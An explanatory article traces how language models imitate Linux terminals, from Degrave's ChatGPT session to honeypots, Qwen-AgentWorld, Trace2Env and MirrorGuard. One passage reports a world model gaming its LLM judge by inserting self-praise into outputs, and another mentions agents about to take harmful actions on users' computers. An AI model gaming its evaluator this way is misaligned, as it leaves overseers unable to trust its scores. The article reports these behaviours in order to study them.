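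In Degrave's session, the model may have stopped playing the assistant and continued a terminal session, or it may have kept playing an assistant that was pretending to be a terminal, as Degrave had asked. The curly brackets slightly favour the second reading, because Degrave used them for requests in English, which the model still had to respond to. LangChain's rerun favours the first, because its model kept writing terminal output after Degrave's instructions had dropped out of its input, when an assistant would have had no instruction left to pretend. But LangChain used a different model, so the question remains open for ChatGPT.

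Command lines could apparently still make later assistants write out of character. After Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ability to use a computer in October 2024, an account run by the model commented on *Simulators*. According to the comment, Claude writes less like its usual self when a user enters a command to display a file that doesn't exist. The file must seem to exist already, so that Claude appears to be showing old text instead of composing a reply. Degrave's terminal relied on the same pretence. The comment is only a model's account of its own behavior and includes no measurements.

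The idea is still current at Anthropic. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. In their view, a user then interacts with something like a character in a story the model is writing. They base this on models' behavior, how the effects of training generalise, and studies of models' internal workings.

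Unlike Shanahan and colleagues, who introduced role-play as an "antidote to anthropomorphism", Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant. They expect a character that a model learned from human writing to behave in human ways. But an assistant can also reason from evidence about itself, such as a record of what it did earlier, and that involves more than choosing among characters in the training data. Their advice is also little use for a terminal, which has no psychology. Degrave's session better fits janus's older idea, which was not limited to characters.

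### Whether changes have the right consequences

So far, "simulate" has had no exact meaning. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, proposes one, called causal abstractive simulation. It begins with an observer who has a causal model of the real thing, which is a list of variables and rules for how they affect one another. The observer turns states of the real thing into prompts and interprets the language model's replies as outcomes. The simulation succeeds if

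*M*ₒ(Prₒ) = τ(*M*ʟ(Prʟ))

The left side gives the probabilities of the outcomes the observer expects from the real thing. On the right, *M*ʟ(Prʟ) gives the probabilities of the language model's replies to the observer's prompts, and τ translates those replies into outcomes. A looser version allows a small difference between the two sides.

Simmons applies this to a coin toss. Suppose a language model gives "Heads" a probability of 51% and "Tails" 49%. It simulates a coin almost perfectly if it picks between them at random with those probabilities, but if it always picks the more likely word, it answers "Heads" every time. LangChain's terminal probably had this fault, because LangChain had turned the randomness off. It should have printed the same number twice if asked for a random number in two identical new sessions.

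One of Simmons's starting assumptions is that a system can simulate something for one person and not for another. A language model that answers "H" and "T" fails for an observer who accepts only the full words, but succeeds for one who also accepts the letters. Similarly, ChatGPT's terminal worked for Degrave, who mostly expected files to persist and simple programs to give the right answer, but it often failed for Neal, who also counted bytes.

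However, the equation compares only overall probabilities, so a simulation can pass even when it pairs causes with the wrong effects. For example, half of all users might save the letter A in a file and the other half B. A faulty terminal that showed every user the wrong letter would still pass, because half of the displays would show A and half B, as they would on a real computer. Simmons's successful coin has the same problem. In the observer's causal model, the coin's starting position determines how it lands, but the observer uses the same prompts for both positions, so the language model can't respond to the difference.

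The definition does make room for interventions, which are deliberate changes to the simulated thing, but Simmons leaves them out of the coin examples to keep them short. A stricter test for a terminal would make one change at a time and check the result of each:

*P*(output | change) on the real computer = *P*(output | change) in the simulation

This has to hold for every change that the observer cares about. Degrave's session hardly tested it, because he never altered his file of jokes and displayed it again. In Neal's session, a one-letter change to a program's source code had the right effect on its output. But when he extended his list of numbers down to 1, ChatGPT dropped 17 from the numbers it showed as containing the digit 1. On a real computer, adding smaller numbers to a list can't remove a larger one. By this standard, ChatGPT simulated a Linux computer for some simple changes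 to short files, but for many others it only wrote text that looked like Linux output.

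## Simulated terminals put to use and measured, 2023–2026

### Decoys for intruders

Text that only looks like Linux output may be enough for a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what intruders do. Intruders soon recognize a simple decoy with a few fixed replies. A real machine is more convincing, but it lets them run real programs. A language model can reply to any command without executing it.

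The month after Degrave's post, McKee and Noever (2023), in *Chatbots in a Honeypot World*, tested ChatGPT as a honeypot. Their Linux prompt was almost word for word the one Degrave had used, but they cited a Reddit post about the trick instead of his. By changing a few words, they also got ChatGPT to imitate Windows and Mac command lines and a programming notebook. They then tried ten tasks an intruder might attempt, such as looking through folders, installing a program, mapping the network and hiding changes to a file. ChatGPT's replies were plausible, and McKee and Noever estimated that it could continue the simulation for hours before it needed its instructions again.

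No intruder took part in the tests, however, so they showed only that ChatGPT could reply suitably to commands the researchers had chosen. In Neal's much longer session, ChatGPT's list of his files eventually left out two that he had created, and an intruder who noticed such an omission would have good reason to be suspicious.

In *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2026) aim to build honeypots that can run on modest hardware. Their language models are very small, with about 60 to 600 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Much of a command's output never changes, so to make the task easier, their system copies that text from a template and has the model write only the gaps. If a command reports a file's size as `size=128`, for example, the system copies `size=` and the model writes `128`.

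They made the templates from 18.7 million recorded outputs, collected on machines with 25 different file systems. For each group of similar commands, a program kept the stretches of text that appeared in every output in the same order. When a new command arrives, a separate small model picks a template for it, or picks none and leaves the main model to write everything. Ragsdale and Boppana trained these models on a million examples from one further machine and tested them on 1,000 commands. They scored each output by

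similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer text)

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the predicted output into the real one.

| Characters left for the model to write | No template | Template the system picked | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 64 | 0.812 | 0.903 | 0.964 |
| 257 or more | 0.790 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| All outputs | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.824 |

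The last column is an upper limit, because Ragsdale and Boppana chose the best template using the real output, which a working honeypot wouldn't have. Even so, templates clearly help when the gaps are short, but not with the longest gaps, where the model still has to write the difficult part. If the copied text isn't counted, similarity falls from 0.860 for gaps of 1 to 16 characters to 0.510 for the longest.

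The scoring is also more lenient than it looks. Printing `size=129` for a 128-byte file scores nearly 0.9, although the only fact in the output is wrong. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model given only a description of the machine, scored 0.488, and the conventional honeypot Cowrie scored 0.354. Unlike the small models, neither had been trained on the machine's outputs.

All the tests used single commands, so they don't show whether the small models could keep track of files over a session. Ragsdale and Boppana suggest combining their templates with a system that stores the state separately.

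### Practice computers for AI agents

The other main use is training agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agents normally need a large number of real computers to practise on. A language model can replace those computers by predicting how an environment, such as a terminal, would respond to an action. A model used this way is called a language world model.

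In June 2026 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba described two such models in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The models imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, Android phones and web browsers. The terminal prompt begins "You are a Terminal World Model", a more formal version of Degrave's request. It can also supply details that Degrave left ChatGPT to make up, such as the operating system, installed software and free disk space. It can specify failures too. In one example, a PyTorch installation has to finish downloading and then fail because the disk is full.

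Kenoubi guessed in 2022 that a language model would do much better if it learned from an actual terminal. The Qwen team trained the models this way in three stages, using more than 10 million recorded interactions across the seven environments.

In the first stage, continual pre-training, the model learned to predict the environment's replies in recorded sessions, one piece of text at a time. The team also trained it on writing about subjects such as law and medicine, because a model can't imitate a hospital's computer system without knowing some medicine.

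The Qwen team then applied supervised fine-tuning, using about 7,100 examples that included written reasoning before each prediction. ChatGPT wrote no such reasoning before it got Neal's countdown loop wrong. One of the team's examples shows how reasoning can help. The model inferred that a web server had never started because a piece of software was missing. A request to the server would therefore return nothing, and the program waiting for the reply would print a particular error.

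The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes predictions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to make predictions like those that scored well. Another language model, acting as a judge, provided most of the score. The model began to insert praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without improving the predictions. The team limited this by adding automatic checks that praise couldn't influence and by giving the judge stricter instructions.

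### Scoring an imaginary terminal

The Qwen team also built a test called AgentWorldBench from sessions in which leading AI models had worked in real environments. The model under test reads a real session up to some point, along with the next action, and predicts the result. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with what really happened and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of five dimensions:

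- Format: whether the layout is right, including details such as the terminal's prompt line.
- Factuality: whether stated facts, such as the contents of a file, are correct.
- Consistency: whether the output agrees with itself and with the earlier session.
- Realism: whether it resembles the way the real system behaves.
- Quality: whether it is complete without being padded.

The judge requires an exact match only where the session determines the output. If the agent has written a file and then displays it, the predicted contents must be exactly right. But nothing in the session determines the number that Linux assigns to a newly started program, so if the real number was 18204, a prediction of 42731 is just as good. For software that was already on the machine, the judge accepts any plausible version number.

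On the terminal part of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.18 out of 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model 57.73, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 53.69. These scores are averages of the judge's 1-to-5 ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and not percentages of correct outputs. Claude's score corresponds to an average rating of about 3.4. The special training raised the larger Qwen model's terminal score by 2.4 points and the smaller one's by nearly 8.

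The Qwen team also tested whether agents learn from the simulation. It generated 4,000 practice environments modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that does everyday computer work such as sorting email and managing files. An agent that practised in them improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two tests of such work. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the benefit depended on the specially trained model.

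In one case, an agent that learned to search the web using invented results about fictional worlds outscored one that had practised on a live search engine, by 50.3 to 45.6 on a test with real searches. The team had told the world model to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent trained on them learned to open the pages and read them. The other agent often found enough in the live search results and learned to open fewer pages. The advantage therefore came from controlling what the search results contained, and it doesn't show that the simulation was accurate.

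Practice with simulated software tools lowered an agent's score on the Tool Decathlon test from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 only when the team gave the world model instructions that described the hidden contents of the environment and the errors it should produce. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the drop to missing information about the environment, which made the world model's replies unreliable.

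Learning to predict environments can also help a model act in them. After the Qwen team trained an agent to make such predictions, without practice carrying out tasks, its success rate on real terminal tasks rose from 33% to 40%.

### A separate record of the state

AgentWorldBench tests one prediction at a time and always supplies the real history. In a whole simulated session, the history is the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (October 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system designed to keep longer sessions accurate.

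Trace2Env first turns recordings of real sessions into a reference work, which its developers call a worldbook. This contains examples of commands and their outputs, together with general rules that a language model has drawn from them. During a simulation, the system also keeps a list of current facts, such as which files exist and which packages the user has installed. For each command it produces

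(Δₜ, oₜ) ~ *p*(Δ, o | K, sₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, cₜ)

Here K is the worldbook, s the recorded state, M the earlier commands and outputs, and c the new command. The model proposes an output, o, and a list of state changes, Δ. An ordinary program checks the changes and saves those it accepts. This design is closer to a virtual machine, but a language model still proposes most of the new state and can get it wrong.

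In one test, an agent installed the pandas package, which needs several others. Earlier output had shown that some of these were already on the machine. With a plain prompt, the model predicted that only pandas would be installed. Trace2Env, which had recorded the existing packages, correctly predicted that two more would be installed along with pandas.

The table gives the terminal scores on AgentWorldBench when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the predictions.

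| Dimension | Plain prompt | Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 66.2 | 80.7 |
| Factuality | 41.7 | 50.5 |
| Consistency | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Realism | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| Quality | 52.9 | 60.6 |
| Average | 55.76 | 65.42 |

Little of this improvement came from recording the state. Consistency improved least, and when the researchers switched off the state record, the average fell by only about one point, close to the margin of error. This makes sense because the model could still work out the state by reading the whole real session. The recordings of past sessions contributed more, especially on the 42 of the 354 test cases whose tasks also appeared in the recordings.

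Accuracy also requires time and money. Each predicted output took about 38 seconds and cost about 19 cents, whereas a real terminal handles most simple commands almost instantly.

### A consistent but false world

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* also tested whole sessions, using ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves household objects. An agent attempted 100 tasks in a simulated version of the game, and the study then replayed its actions in the real one. When a model with a plain prompt simulated the game, the agent succeeded in 97% of the tasks, but only 3% of its action sequences worked in the real game. With Trace2Env, it succeeded in 88% of the tasks, and 85% of the sequences worked. An agent playing the real game from the start succeeded in 93%.

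One task, to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table, shows how this happened. The agent was carrying one box and typed a command beginning with "put". The real game doesn't accept that command and replies "Nothing happens." The plainly prompted model wrote that the box was now on the table. Its later replies were consistent with that mistake, so the agent, its hands supposedly empty, could pick up the second box, put that on the table too, and finish the task. In the real game, the agent was still holding the first box and couldn't pick up another, so the rest of its actions failed.

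Trace2Env returned a message that nothing had happened. The agent checked what it was carrying, asked for help, learned that the right word was "move", and completed the task with actions that also worked in the real game.

The model's consistency made its mistake harder to notice. If its later output had shown the agent still holding the first box, the agent might have tried something else. An agent trained in such a world would also be rewarded for using a command that doesn't work.

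The drop from 97% to 3% probably exaggerates how badly plain prompting works in general. Most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, so a simulation that wrongly accepts "put" commands could ruin nearly all of them, although the researchers don't report how many runs failed for this reason. In a second game, about school science experiments, success fell from 92.5% to 45% on replay with the plainly prompted simulation, and from 87.5% to 60% with Trace2Env. Even Trace2Env's simulation of this game often led the agent to actions that didn't work.

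### Rehearsing dangerous actions

A simulated computer is also useful when an action would do damage on a real one. In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop agents from doing harmful things on people's computers, such as deleting important files or following a link to a fake login page. They needed thousands of examples of agents about to make such mistakes. Collecting these on real computers would have meant repeatedly damaging and restoring the machines.

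They therefore used a language model to simulate the computer. Models that do this from text alone may treat a deleted file as if it still existed, so they kept the files and open windows in a separate, structured record, much as Trace2Env does. They used the resulting examples to train a second model, which reads an agent's reasoning before it acts and rewrites any part that would lead to harm. For example, an agent about to change the permissions of a file it hadn't examined would first check what the file was.

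The trained model was then tested with agents that used real graphical screens. It reduced the rate of unsafe behavior in ByteDance's UI-TARS agent from 66.5% to 13.0%. On average, it caused agents to refuse about 5% of harmless tasks. The text simulation therefore taught some useful caution without having to predict every output correctly.

### ChatGPT gets a real computer

For most ChatGPT users, the simpler solution was a tool called code interpreter, which OpenAI announced on 23 March 2023, less than four months after Degrave's post. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* explained that a language model by itself can only "emit text", so another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. Code interpreter gave ChatGPT a real Python session and temporary disk space on an isolated computer, which stored files and results throughout a conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release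 notes* (2026), OpenAI first gave the tool to a small group from a waiting list and began releasing it to all subscribers of the paid Plus plan on 6 July 2023.

In June 2024, a blogger explored this computer in *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*. The blogger asked ChatGPT to run Linux commands through Python, and unlike the commands Degrave had typed into the chat, these actually ran. The machine had two processors and one gigabyte of memory, and it could run a program that the blogger uploaded. Although the machine was real, it reported 8 exabytes (8 billion gigabytes) of disk space, which the blogger took to be an error.

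Unlike Degrave's imaginary machine, the real one couldn't reach the internet, because OpenAI had blocked outside connections for safety. By January 2026, Willison had found that ChatGPT could download files from public web addresses to its computer. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and each have their own computer in the cloud.
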